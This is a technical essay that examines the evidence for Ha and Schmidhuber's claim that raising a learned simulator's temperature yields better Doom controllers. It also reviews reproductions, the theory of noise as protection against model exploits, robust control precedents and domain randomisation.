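The case for *added* noise rests on one comparison, between 868 ± 511 frames at the fitted temperature and 1092 ± 556 at 1.15, a difference of 224 frames, or 26%.

The standard deviations are large because single rollouts vary so much, with some ending early and others lasting several times as long. The average of 100 rollouts is much steadier. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{100}$, so about 51 frames for the first controller and 56 for the second. The standard error of the difference is

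$$\sqrt{51.1^2 + 55.6^2} \approx 75.5,$$

and 224 is about three times that. If the two controllers were equally good, a gap this large would turn up by chance in roughly 3 of 1,000 such tests. More rollouts of the same two controllers would probably confirm that the second one is better.

The calculation compares two particular controllers, but the claim about noise is about the effect of training at a temperature of 1.15 rather than 1.00. CMA-ES starts from random candidates and scores them on random rollouts, so repeating the whole search at the same temperature would produce a different controller with a different real score, and a hundred rollouts of one controller give no information about that variation.

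Ha and Schmidhuber do not state how many controllers they trained at each temperature. For a temperature of 1.15, they describe one best agent, which averaged 959 frames over 1,024 dream rollouts and then 1,092 in the real game. They probably did one training run per temperature. If so, the comparison between temperatures rests on a single run at each.

A little variation between training runs would be enough to undo the result. If a controller's true real-game score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, and there is one run at each temperature, the standard error of the difference becomes $\sqrt{75.5^2 + 2s^2}$. If $s$ is 60 frames, the gain falls from three standard errors to two. If $s$ is 150, which would be modest for scores around 1,000, the gain is one standard error and could easily be luck.

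Within the run at $\tau = 1.15$, Ha and Schmidhuber picked the best agent by its dream score, which is fair because they did not use the real game to choose it. But they call $\tau$ a hyperparameter to tune, meaning a setting that the experimenter chooses by trial, and the figure of 1,092 is the best of five real-game results. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate how well the chosen setting performs. It also means that real-game scores influenced the choice of simulator, even though no controller trained in the real game.

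Ha and Schmidhuber did not evolve the same controller in the real game, so the experiment also does not show how dream training compares with training there. The leaderboard score came from a different agent, so beating it by 272 frames does not isolate the effect of dream training, let alone that of the temperature.

The drop from 1092 at 1.15 to 753 at 1.30 is statistically clearer, at almost six standard errors, although this comparison too may involve only one controller at each temperature. The controller trained at 1.30 was also much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 139 instead of 556, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky. On average, though, it only just reached the 750 frames needed to solve the task and did worse than the controller trained with no extra noise. If noise helps here, it helps within a narrow range, since the best temperature is only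 0.15 above the baseline and 1.30 was the next one tested.

### What happened when others tried it

The most direct challenge to the temperature results comes from *Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021), which proposes a rival way to vary a learned simulator, by randomly switching off parts of the network, and compares it with Ha and Schmidhuber's system on the same game. In a footnote, Wellmer and Kwok state that they could not reproduce the temperature results. They do not give the scores they got, the temperatures they tried or the number of controllers they trained, so readers cannot tell whether they found no benefit or just a smaller one.

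They did reproduce the baseline. Their ordinary world model, without the dropout method or a raised temperature, produced a controller that survived 849 ± 499 frames over 1,000 real rollouts, close to the original 868 at $\tau = 1$. This is mild evidence that scores don't vary widely between training runs, but two runs are too few to estimate the variation, and they came from different code.

The code page for Wellmer's reimplementation of Ha and Schmidhuber gives the same real score of 849 ± 499, so this is probably the same result and not a second confirmation. It also gives a virtual score of 1465 ± 633, compared with 1145 ± 690 in the original. Controllers trained in the two dreams at the same nominal temperature therefore had almost equal real scores, but the virtual score exceeded the real one by 616 frames in the reimplementation and by 277 in the original.

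Wellmer lists three differences from the original. His version decides at random whether the agent dies instead of using the 50% cutoff, drops a special weighting of the death signal during M's training, and trains M only on sequences that begin at the start of an episode. Any of these could have made the dream easier. The comparison also shows that $\tau$ alone does not determine how hard a dream is, so a value of 1.15 that works for one trained model may be wrong for another.

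Ha and Schmidhuber's released code uses a temperature of 1.25, whereas their best published score came from a temperature of 1.15. The supplied controller should average over 900 frames in 100 real rollouts. That falls between the published scores of 1,092 at 1.15 and 753 at 1.30, as expected if performance peaks near 1.15 and then declines. But it is also close to the 868 at 1.00, so it adds little evidence that noise helps.

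*World Models Implementation In Chainer*, Mufti's student reimplementation from the University of Edinburgh, gives commands for training and testing at $\tau = 1.15$. Its agent survived 680 ± 411 frames over 100 real rollouts, well below the original 1,092 and the 750 needed to solve the task.

There are several possible reasons. Mufti stopped training the controller early for lack of time. He also added noise to the first frame of each dream to get more varied scenarios, which as far as he knew the original did not do. His game may have differed from the original too, since he wrote his own connection to VizDoom and his random player survived 278 ± 100 frames, compared with 210 ± 108. He reports no controller trained at 1.00, so his result is weak evidence about whether the higher temperature helped or hurt.

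The most recent attempt, cybertronai's *world-models-vizdoom-dream*, is a toy version that replaces Doom with a five-by-five grid, in which an agent on the bottom row dodges one falling fireball at a time for up to 60 steps. Its M is deterministic and has no mixture to apply a temperature to, so the program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to each predicted latent vector. It also stops dream rollouts after 40 steps to limit the build-up of prediction errors.

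This is the only reproduction that reports several training runs. Over five random seeds, the dream-trained controllers survived 36.3 steps on average in the real grid, compared with 23.2 for random play and 56.9 for controllers trained in the real grid. Two of the five dream-trained controllers survived about 50 steps, while the other three survived between 25 and 29, not far above random play.

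The five scores have a standard deviation of about 13 steps, or 35% of their mean. If Take Cover controllers varied nearly that much, a 26% gain from a single pair of runs would be very weak evidence of improvement. The toy uses much smaller networks and a simpler evolution strategy than the original, so its spread suggests that Take Cover scores may also vary between runs, but not by how much. cybertronai mistakenly compares this spread with the ± 556 in Ha and Schmidhuber's result, which measures how much one controller's rollouts differ from each other.

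cybertronai also reports that transfer to the real grid collapses when the added noise is zero, without giving scores. Even taken at face value, this doesn't show that noise beyond the fitted level helps. With zero noise the dream is fully deterministic, which makes it the counterpart of Ha and Schmidhuber's coldest dreams and not of $\tau = 1$.

The size of the noise supports this reading. M's average squared error in predicting the latent vector levels off at about 0.02. If the average runs over coordinates, the typical error is 0.14 per coordinate, which is also the standard deviation of a Gaussian fitted to those errors by maximum likelihood. The program adds noise of 0.15, so the toy dream is about as noisy as an ordinary probabilistic model of the same data would be.

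None of these reproductions reports scores for several controllers trained at each temperature, 1.00 and 1.15, which would settle the question. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 150 frames, training ten controllers at each temperature would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 67 frames, small enough to detect a true gain of 224 frames clearly. The released code needs four to five hours on a 64-core machine to evolve a decent controller, so all twenty would take 80 to 100 hours. A thorough version would also retrain M several times, since every new M has its own errors for a controller to exploit.

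## Why noise could block exploits, and where the argument fails

Ha and Schmidhuber expected a noisier dream to produce a better controller for two reasons. A model that predicts a single future is easy to exploit wherever that prediction is wrong, and sampling from a range of futures makes the exploits harder to find. They also expected an agent that survives a noisy dream to do well in the less noisy real game. Imperfect models are almost always exploitable, so noise cannot remove every exploit, but it might remove the ones that yield the most reward.

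### The fragile-exploit argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. An exploit works only if the policy carries out a precise sequence of steps.
2. Noise that changes at every step disrupts precise sequences.
3. A sound policy, meaning one that also works in the real environment, loses little from the same noise.

If all three are true, noise lowers the exploit's dream score more than the sound policy's. With enough noise, the sound policy scores higher and the optimiser selects it.

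For example, suppose an exploit in Take Cover lets the agent survive the full 2,100 frames, but only after 20 exact steps. If any step goes wrong, the agent survives 200 frames. A sound policy survives 900 frames, so without noise the exploit wins easily. Now add enough noise that each step of the exploit succeeds with probability 0.9. All 20 steps succeed about 12% of the time, and the exploit's average score is

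$$0.9^{20} \times 2100 + (1 - 0.9^{20}) \times 200 \approx 431.$$

If the same noise lowers the sound policy's score from 900 to 800, the sound policy now wins by about 370 frames.

The exploit loses so much because the probabilities of its steps succeeding multiply, so the loss depends heavily on the number of steps. At the same noise level, an exploit with ten exact steps would average 862 frames and still beat the sound policy, while one with eleven would average 796 and narrowly lose.

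The 7% widening of M's Gaussians between temperatures of 1.00 and 1.15 could also matter, because its effect multiplies over many steps. Suppose each step of an exploit succeeds if the noise stays within a fixed range, equal to 1.96 standard deviations either side of its expected value at a temperature of 1.00. This happens 95% of the time at 1.00 and about 93% of the time at 1.15. Over 20 steps, the chance of success falls from 36% to 25%, and the exploit's average score falls from 881, roughly level with the sound policy, to 669, well below it.

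### Exploits that survive the noise

The first premise fails when the model is broadly wrong. Suppose no monster ever fired in the recordings, so M never learned to produce a fireball. Every policy then survives for 2,100 frames in the dream. Noise makes the images less steady but doesn't create fireballs, because M has no fireball component for a higher temperature to make more likely. In the dream at a temperature of 0.10, by contrast, M had learned to produce fireballs, and only the sampling kept them from appearing.

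A policy can also exploit a broad error. Suppose any movement to the left makes a fireball vanish in the dream, and noise independently causes each attempt to fail with probability 0.1. A policy that keeps moving left needs only one success, and the chance that the fireball is still there after five attempts is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The same noise level as in the earlier example therefore hardly affects this exploit.

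Even with noise, a precise exploit can still beat the sound policy if the agent loses little by failing. If the agent in the 20-step example could try three times before settling for 200 frames, it would succeed 32% of the time and average 812 frames, again more than the sound policy's 800.

Policies can also correct for noise. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller reacts to what it observes at every step, so if noise pushes the dream slightly off course, the next action can push it back. The risk of failure then no longer compounds as it does in the 20-step calculation, which treats the exploit as a fixed sequence that a single mistake ruins.

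The dream is already noisy at the fitted temperature of 1.00, so an exploit that works there must tolerate a fair amount of noise. The case for raising the temperature further therefore depends on exploits that work at 1.00 but fail at 1.15. The 7% example shows that such exploits may exist, but nobody has counted them.

The exploit in Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment could be of either kind. The monsters held their fire in some rollouts but not others, which would fit either a delicate trick that often failed or a broad error that applied only in certain situations. Ha and Schmidhuber did not measure how precise the agent's movements had to be. One test would be to replace a small share of the controller's actions with random ones and count how many fireballs still vanish.

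The third premise can fail too, because good behaviour is sometimes precise. Suppose a policy slips between two fireballs by taking ten exact steps, and scores 900 frames if it succeeds and 200 if it fails. If noise in the dream reduces the chance of success at each step to 90%, the policy averages only 444 frames there. A timid policy that scores 500 with or without noise would beat it in the dream, even though the precise policy is much better in a real game without that noise.

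### Noise as smoothing

There is a more general way to state the argument, which doesn't depend on sequences. Let $V(s)$ be the *value function*, the return that a policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. If noise moves the next state from $s$ to $s + \xi$, the policy's training depends on the average value of the states around $s$. For small noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, independent between coordinates,

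$$\mathbb{E}[V(s+\xi)] \approx V(s) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial s_i^2}.$$

The second derivatives measure curvature. They are large and negative at the top of a sharp peak, so averaging lowers the value there a lot. They are small on a gentle hill and zero on a plateau. Noise therefore lowers the value of a fragile exploit, which is a sharp peak in the model's value function, but not the value of a broad error, which is a plateau.

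Suppose the value is 200 almost everywhere in a two-dimensional state space, but a false peak rises to 2,100 and a genuine hill rises to 900. Both are Gaussian, with widths of 0.1 and 1 respectively. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the average value at the top of the peak to 580 and at the top of the hill to 873, so the hill now has the higher value. For the false peak, the approximation above would give −5,500, which is absurd. It holds only when the noise is small compared with the width of the feature, so it works well for gentle hills but not for the sharpest exploits.

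A well-known result about ordinary neural networks is similar. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied networks that learn to match recorded targets while fresh random noise disturbs their inputs. Expanding the network's output $y(x + \xi)$ to second order gives the usual squared error plus $\eta^2$ times a penalty, where $\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise. The penalty has two parts. One is the squared slope of the output, and the other multiplies the second derivative by the prediction error. At the best solution, the output equals the average target for that input, so the second part averages out and leaves

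$$\tilde{E} = E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k,i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

Bishop shows that, for large data sets and a flexible enough network, training with small input noise is equivalent to penalising steep slopes directly.

Bishop's result doesn't transfer directly to the dream. In his setting, noise changes the input but not the target, so the network learns to respond less to small changes. In a dream, the rollout continues from the noisy state, so the noise also changes what happens next. Ha and Schmidhuber's method also has no value network to smooth, because CMA-ES uses only total scores. The averaging argument still applies to those scores, but Bishop's penalty on slopes does not.

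### Why a smooth value function limits the damage from model errors

Most recent methods do train a value network. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, argue that its smoothness determines how much harm a model error does. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which is the largest change in value per unit of distance between two states. If the model predicts $\hat{s}'$ when the true next state is $s'$, the resulting error in value is at most

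$$|V(\hat{s}') - V(s')| \le L\,\|\hat{s}' - s'\|.$$

If a prediction is off by 0.1, the resulting error in value is at most 1 point when $L = 10$ but can reach 100 points when $L = 1000$. The same model can therefore be harmless with one value function and misleading with another.

Their theorem extends this to a whole training process. With unlimited data and many rounds of training, the average gap between the learned values and the optimal ones is at most

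$$\frac{2\gamma C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\max_k \delta_k + 4\epsilon^2 L^2\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ bounds the average prediction error of the best available model, and $\delta_k$ is the error from fitting the value network in round $k$. $C$ measures how far the states that policies can reach differ from the states in the data. Halving $L$ reduces the last term to a quarter, which helps as much as halving the model's prediction error.

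However, a smaller $L$ also makes it harder for the network to represent the correct values, so $\delta_k$ grows. Zheng and colleagues tested this trade-off on a simulated inverted pendulum by limiting the network's weights. The fitting error fell sharply as the limit on $L$ rose from 100 to 1,000 and then levelled off. The error caused by the model kept rising with $L$, and performance was best with limits between about 1,000 and 4,000.

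The theorem gives little protection against exploitation. It assumes a deterministic environment and averages prediction errors over the data, while an exploiting policy moves to states that the data don't cover. If a policy can reach states with no data at all, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The proof also treats an average prediction error below $2\epsilon$ as if it meant that almost every error was below $2\epsilon$. A model that is perfect on 99% of transitions and wrong by $100\epsilon$ on the rest has an average error of only $\epsilon$, but an optimiser could exploit those rare large errors.

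### Four kinds of model on Humanoid

The experiments by Zheng and colleagues are more informative. They used MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which trains a policy and a value network on transitions generated by a model, to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk (the Humanoid task). They compared a single network with an ensemble of seven, testing deterministic and probabilistic versions of each, with eight training runs for each of the four models.

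The probabilistic ensemble produced a much better policy than the other models. Its mean squared prediction error was about the same as the single deterministic network's, so better accuracy does not explain the result. But the value network trained with the ensemble was much smoother, and model errors distorted its values much less. Zheng and colleagues suggest that variation in the ensemble's predictions smooths the value network. This variation comes from switching between networks and from the random noise in each one's output.

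If smoothness is what matters, it should also help without an ensemble or any noise in the simulator. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained with one deterministic model and added a penalty to the value network's loss, which they call robust regularisation. For each state, the program searches within 0.1 in each coordinate for the state whose estimated value differs most, and the penalty is the square of that difference.

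On five simulated robot tasks, the single model with this penalty did about as well as the probabilistic ensemble or better, with the clearest gains on Humanoid, Ant and Walker. On Humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% as many steps in the real environment. Training on Walker took 45 hours, compared with 60 for the ensemble. Spectral normalisation, which limits the slope of the value network everywhere, helped much less on the three harder tasks.

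This is good evidence that much of the ensemble's advantage on these tasks came from smoothing. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because Zheng and colleagues tuned its weight separately for each task. They also limited model rollouts to a single step from a recorded state, so a policy could not steer the model through a long series of errors, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber's dreams could run for 2,100 steps.

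### Random noise and worst-case noise

Zheng and colleagues also tested random noise more directly on Walker by replacing the worst nearby state in the penalty with a randomly chosen one. This reduced the distortion from model errors somewhat and gave slightly better performance than the plain deterministic model, but it was far less effective than the worst-case search.

Random noise changes the value much less than worst-case noise when there are many dimensions. Suppose the value has the same slope along each of 100 coordinates, and noise can move each coordinate up or down by at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case, every coordinate moves in the harmful direction, and the value changes by 100 times the slope times $\epsilon$. With uniform random noise, most of the movements cancel out, and the typical change is only about 6 times the slope times $\epsilon$. Random noise will almost never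 point in the direction where the value function is most fragile, which an optimiser searches for systematically.

The random noise in this test was part of a penalty on the value network, not part of the simulator, so the test doesn't directly measure the effect of a higher temperature. A further experiment, on Ant, is closer to Ha and Schmidhuber's dream environment. Replacing the deterministic model with a single probabilistic one improved both forms of regularisation, and spectral normalisation then outperformed the probabilistic ensemble, so the ordinary noise of a fitted model did help here. But none of these experiments raised the noise above the fitted level, as Ha and Schmidhuber's proposal requires.

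### Linear-quadratic control: where the effect of noise has an exact answer

In control theory there is a standard problem simple enough to work out exactly what noise does to the best policy. In *linear-quadratic control*, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the controller minimises a sum of squares. The simplest version has one state $x$, the distance from a target, and one action $u$:

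$$x' = x + bu.$$

The number $b$ is the strength of the action. In the model, $b = 1$. The aim is to keep the sum of squared distances as small as possible, with no penalty on actions. The controller uses the rule $u = -kx$, where $k$ is its *gain*, so each step multiplies the distance by $1 - bk$.

Without noise, the best gain is $k = 1$, which brings the state to the target in one step. Now add random noise $w$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$ to the next state. The expected squared distance becomes

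$$(1-k)^2x^2 + s^2.$$

The noise worsens the score by the same amount whatever the gain, so $k = 1$ is still best. However noisy the simulator is, the optimal controller is the same as for a noiseless one. This property is called *certainty equivalence*, and it means that adding noise doesn't make the controller any more robust.

The result changes if the noise affects the strength of the action. Suppose $b$ varies randomly at each step around a mean of 1, with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared distance is then

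$$\left[(1-k)^2 + \sigma^2k^2\right]x^2, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad k = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Larger actions now add more noise, so the best controller takes smaller ones. In the real system, where $b$ is constant, the state settles at the target only if $|1 - bk| < 1$, so $b$ must be between 0 and $2/k$. With $k = 1$, the stable range is (0, 2). With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the gain $k$ falls to 0.8 and the range widens to (0, 2.5).

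If the true strength is 2.2, the controller with gain 1 overshoots further each time, and after ten steps the state is about six times as far from the target as at the start. With gain 0.8, the distance shrinks to about 6% of its original size. If the model was right and $b = 1$, the controller with gain 0.8 leaves 20% of the distance after each step, and its total cost is only about 4% higher. But no amount of this noise protects against an action whose effect is opposite to the one the model predicts, since the lower end of the range stays at 0.

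A quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere, so by the smoothing formula, additive noise lowers the value of every option equally and does not change which one is best. Noise that grows with the action lowers the value of large actions more.

### When additive noise does help

Certainty equivalence depends on a quadratic cost, which many tasks don't have. In Take Cover, the agent loses everything if a fireball hits it and nothing if the fireball just misses.

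Suppose an agent must choose how far from a cliff edge to walk. It loses 10 points for each unit of distance and 1,000 points for a fall. If random noise in its position has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best distance is about 0.35. Doubling the noise in the simulator to 0.2 raises the best distance to about 0.65. Suppose the real noise is 0.1, but the real edge is 0.3 closer than in the model. The policy from the less noisy simulator then falls 32% of the time, while the policy from the noisier one falls about 0.02% of the time.

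In this example, additive noise creates a real safety margin by making the agent keep its distance from a danger whose position the model gets slightly wrong. Noise in a fireball's path could teach a Take Cover controller to dodge by a wider margin. This would improve its score in the real game even if the learned simulator contained no exploits, so a better score after training with noise does not prove that the noise blocked an exploit.

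### The noise has to match the error

*Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers, 2020) studies the general version of the problem, with many states and actions and noise on any of the coefficients. Noise is *multiplicative* if its effect grows with the state or the action. The paper shows how a controller that is stable under such noise is guaranteed to be stable when the coefficients are wrong by a fixed amount.

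In the one-dimensional case, suppose $x' = (a + \gamma)x$, where $\gamma$ is fresh noise at each step with mean zero and variance $\alpha$. The average squared state shrinks to zero exactly when $a^2 + \alpha < 1$. If it does, the system without noise is also stable when its coefficient is wrong by any fixed amount $y$ that satisfies

$$|y| \le \sqrt{a^2 + \alpha} - |a|.$$

For $a = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, the guaranteed margin is about 0.27. This guarantee grows with the noise and falls to zero without it, but the system is stable for any increase of less than 0.4, whether or not anyone has tested it with noise. Stability under noise proves that some margin exists. Noise adds to the margin only if it leads the designer or the training process to choose a different controller.

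Gravell and colleagues demonstrate this on an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. The model sets the pendulum's mass constant to 5, but the true value is 10. A controller designed as if the model were correct fails on the real pendulum, where deviations grow by about 2% per step. Gravell and colleagues then add multiplicative noise to the coefficient that depends on the mass, and increase the noise as far as their two design methods allow. Both resulting controllers stabilise the real pendulum, and in the long run deviations shrink to less than a quarter of their size at each step.

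This noise on the pendulum's own motion raised the gain on its angle from about 9 to about 104, making the controller much more forceful, because a pendulum that might fall faster than expected needs stronger corrections. Adding noise therefore doesn't always make a policy more cautious, although noise on the action did lower the gain in the one-dimensional example.

Adding noise to protect against one modelling error can reduce protection against another. The published gains can be used to calculate how strong the motor could be before the controller failed, assuming the mass is as modelled. The original controller would keep the pendulum stable with a motor up to 5.3 times as strong as in the model. The controller from the first design method, which adds noise to protect against a wrong mass, would fail with a motor about 1.35 times as strong.

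### Fictitious noise in the design of an estimator

In the 1970s, control engineers deliberately added noise that they knew to be false. In *Optimal Linear Control*, a report on a Honeywell research programme, Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979) describe the problem they wanted to solve. In continuous time, a single-input optimal linear-quadratic controller that observes the full state is guaranteed to keep the system stable if the control becomes half as strong as expected, or stronger by any amount.

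A controller often has to estimate the state from incomplete measurements. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state with a model and then corrects the prediction using the latest measurement. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, used a two-state counterexample to show that adding such a filter removes the guarantee completely. Even when the controller and the filter are each optimal for the model, the combination can fail after a very small change in the real system.

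Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, found a way to recover the margins. As Harvey and colleagues explain, the designer pretends that the system is subject to more random disturbance than it really is. If $Q_0$ describes the actual disturbances, the designer builds the filter for

$$Q(q) = Q_0 + q^2BVB^{\mathsf T},$$

where $B$ describes how the control acts on the state, $V$ is a positive definite matrix the designer chooses, and $q$ sets the amount of fictitious noise. As $q$ grows, the margins approach those of a controller that observes the full state. The estimates become less accurate in return.

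A one-dimensional filter shows how assuming extra noise can both help and hurt. Suppose a quantity drifts randomly with a variance of 0.01 per step, and each measurement has an error variance of 1. The best filter moves its estimate about 10% of the way towards each new measurement. If the designer assumes a drift variance of 1 instead, the filter moves 62% of the way. It depends much less on its model, so errors in the model do less harm. But it also follows more of the measurement noise, and if the true drift variance is 0.01, its typical error rises from 0.31 to 0.67.

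Doyle and Stein's work shows that noise known to be fictitious can make a system more robust, but it is only a partial precedent for raising the temperature. Their noise enters through the same channel as the control, and its purpose is to change the filter. In Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, the closest thing to a filter is M. Raising the temperature leaves M's weights unchanged, so M relies on its own predictions as much as before. At most, the controller may learn to give M's memory less weight relative to the current image.

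### What kind of noise temperature adds

These examples suggest the following matches between errors and noise.

| Error in the model | Noise that can create a margin | Noise that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A false reward that depends on exact states | Noise in those states, wider than the false peak | Noise in unrelated parts of the state |
| A danger in slightly the wrong place | Additive noise in positions | Noise too small to reach the danger |
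| An action stronger than in the model | Noise that scales with the action | Additive noise, if costs are quadratic |
| A pendulum that falls faster than in the model | Noise on the coefficient for its motion | Additive noise, if costs are quadratic |
| A state estimate that relies too much on the model | Fictitious noise in the filter's design | Noise added only while the controller trains |
| A danger that the model cannot produce | None | Any noise around the model's predictions |

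Temperature does not fit neatly into any one row. It widens every Gaussian by the same percentage, so it adds the most noise where M's predictions were already spread out and hardly changes a very confident false prediction. Suppose M predicts a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the true value is 0.5, or 50 standard deviations, away. At a temperature of 1.15, the true value is still about 47 standard deviations away, so the dream will practically never produce it. Additive noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.15 would reduce the distance to about 3.3 standard deviations.

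Raising the temperature also makes rare events more common, which changes the average outcome as well as the spread. Certainty equivalence therefore does not apply, even with quadratic costs. In Take Cover, any extra fireballs would counteract an exploit that works by preventing them. In another game the rare event might be a bonus, and a higher temperature would then produce too many bonuses in the dream.

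## Domain randomisation and how it differs from noise redrawn at every step

Raising a learned simulator's temperature adds fresh noise at every step, but a simulator's errors usually persist. *Domain randomisation* imitates persistent errors by training one policy across many simulators that differ in friction, mass, lighting and so on. Each training episode normally takes place in just one of them. Roboticists use the method mainly with hand-built physics simulators, and the most direct comparisons between it and per-step noise come from experiments on real robots.

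### Averaging over simulators

Let $\xi$ stand for all the adjustable parameters of a simulator, $\rho$ for the distribution from which the designer draws them, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, define domain randomisation as a search for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right].$$

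The program draws a new $\xi$ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The hypothesis is that the real environment behaves like one of the simulators in the range, so the policy only has to interpolate between cases it has practised. If the real friction lies outside the range, or the real environment differs from the simulators in a way that no parameter can express, there is much less reason to expect the policy to transfer.

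Even when reality is inside the range, a policy can fail because training maximises only the average score across simulators. Suppose 5% of the simulators have a slippery floor. A policy that always falls over there loses at most 5% of its possible average score, so training only weakly favours correcting it. If the real floor is slippery, the policy fails every time.

*Visual randomisation* varies what the robot observes, through parameters such as camera position, lighting and textures. *Dynamics randomisation* varies what happens when the robot acts, through parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength. Valassakis and colleagues point out that a policy should ignore visual changes but adapt to changes in the dynamics. For example, a robot should push a block in the same way whatever the lighting, but it should push a heavy block harder than a light one. A policy therefore benefits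 from working out which simulator it is in only when the dynamics are randomised.

### One draw per episode or one draw per step

Let $T_\xi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ be the transition distribution of the simulator with parameters $\xi$. If the program draws $\xi$ once and keeps it, a sequence of states has the probability

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\prod_t T_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

for a given sequence of actions. If it draws a new $\xi$ at every step, independently of the earlier draws, the probability is

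$$\prod_t \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[T_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right] = \prod_t \bar{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The second expression describes an ordinary environment with one transition distribution, $\bar{T}$, which is the average of all the simulators. It is noisier than a typical simulator, but the noise has no pattern to discover. If the agent observes the full state, earlier steps add no information about what happens next, so memory doesn't help.

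The first expression does not split into separate steps in this way. Each transition is evidence about $\xi$, and by Bayes' rule the probability of a given $\xi$ after some experience is proportional to

$$\rho(\xi)\prod_t T_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

A policy with memory can use this evidence to infer the hidden parameters and change its behaviour during the episode.

Suppose an agent should move right at each of ten steps, but in half of all episodes the controls are reversed without the agent being told, so that pressing "right" moves it left. A policy with memory can press "right" once and see which way it moves. Its first move is correct half the time and the other nine are always correct, for an average of 9.5 correct moves. If the reversal is instead redrawn at random before every step, earlier moves don't help predict the next one, and every policy averages 5 correct moves, with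 or without memory.

A policy without memory averages five correct moves out of ten whether the controls stay the same throughout the episode or change at random at every step. If it always presses "right", it makes either ten correct moves or none when the controls stay the same, but between three and seven in 89% of episodes when they change.

Designers can combine the two kinds of randomness, but per-step noise then makes the hidden parameter harder to infer. Suppose the controls are either normal or reversed for a whole ten-move episode, and each move also has a 20% chance of going the wrong way. An agent that knew the controls would average 8 correct moves. The best policy that has to infer them averages about 7.2, because a single move in an unexpected direction could result from either reversed controls or noise.

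Persistent errors also accumulate faster than independent ones. Suppose an unexpected push moves a robot one unit left or right at every step, and the robot does not correct for it. If the push always goes the same way, the robot has moved 80 units after 80 steps. If the direction is chosen at random at every step, the pushes mostly cancel out and the typical displacement is only about 9 units. If a new random direction is chosen every eight steps, it is about 25 units. Noise redrawn at every step can therefore be a poor imitation of a constant error of the same size, which was the weakness of Schneider's early planner.

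### What each kind does to an exploit

Domain randomisation lowers the average score of an exploit that works in only some of the simulators. Suppose a trick lets a Take Cover agent survive for 2,100 frames in 20% of simulators, but only 200 frames in the others. Its average score is 580, so a sound policy that survives 900 frames everywhere beats it. If all the simulators contain the same error, though, the trick scores 2,100 in every one and randomisation gives no protection.

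An agent with memory, however, could try the trick, notice within 50 frames whether it works, and otherwise fall back on dodging. It would then survive 2,100 frames in 20% of simulators and 850 in the rest, for an average of 1,100. This beats the sound policy in training, so the optimiser selects a policy that still looks for the exploit. But the agent gives up on the trick in the real game too, where it survives 850 frames and so loses very little. The result is much worse if a failed attempt kills the agent.

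Noise redrawn at every step can disrupt a delicate exploit even if it works in every simulator, but it also disrupts precise behaviour that works in reality. Domain randomisation disrupts precise behaviour less because it keeps the parameters fixed throughout an episode, so a policy can learn them and then act precisely. This is a reason to prefer domain randomisation when the aim is to stop a policy from exploiting the quirks of one particular simulator while keeping its behaviour precise.

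### A robot arm that learns what it is pushing

Policies can respond to randomised dynamics in two ways. A *robust* policy uses one strategy that works tolerably well in all the simulators, often making small movements it can correct later. An *adaptive* policy infers the dynamics from what has happened so far and acts accordingly. The one-dimensional control problem with $x' = x + bu$ shows the difference. When $b$ varied at every step with a variance of 0.25, the best controller used a fixed gain of 0.8. If $b$ stays the same throughout an episode, an adaptive controller can calculate it exactly from the first movement and reach the target with the second.

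Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, tested whether memory makes this difference on a real robot. Like Ha and Schmidhuber, they wanted to keep policies from exploiting a simulator's peculiarities. Their robot arm had to push a puck across a table to within 7 cm of a random target. They trained the policy entirely in simulation and did little to match the simulator to the real arm.

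The simulator had 95 random parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the height of the table, and the puck's mass and friction. The mass of an arm part ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and joint damping ranged from 0.2 to 20 times its normal value. Most parameters stayed fixed within an episode, but the time between actions and the sensor noise changed at every step.

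During training, a value network received the true parameters so that it could judge the policy's actions more accurately. The policy never received them, since they are unknown on a real robot. Peng and colleagues compared four policies:

| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
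| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helped, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real arm. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because the recurrent policy's lead over each of the other two randomised policies is only about 1.5 standard errors, so luck in the real trials could explain it. The recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of trials when Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, which changed how it slid.

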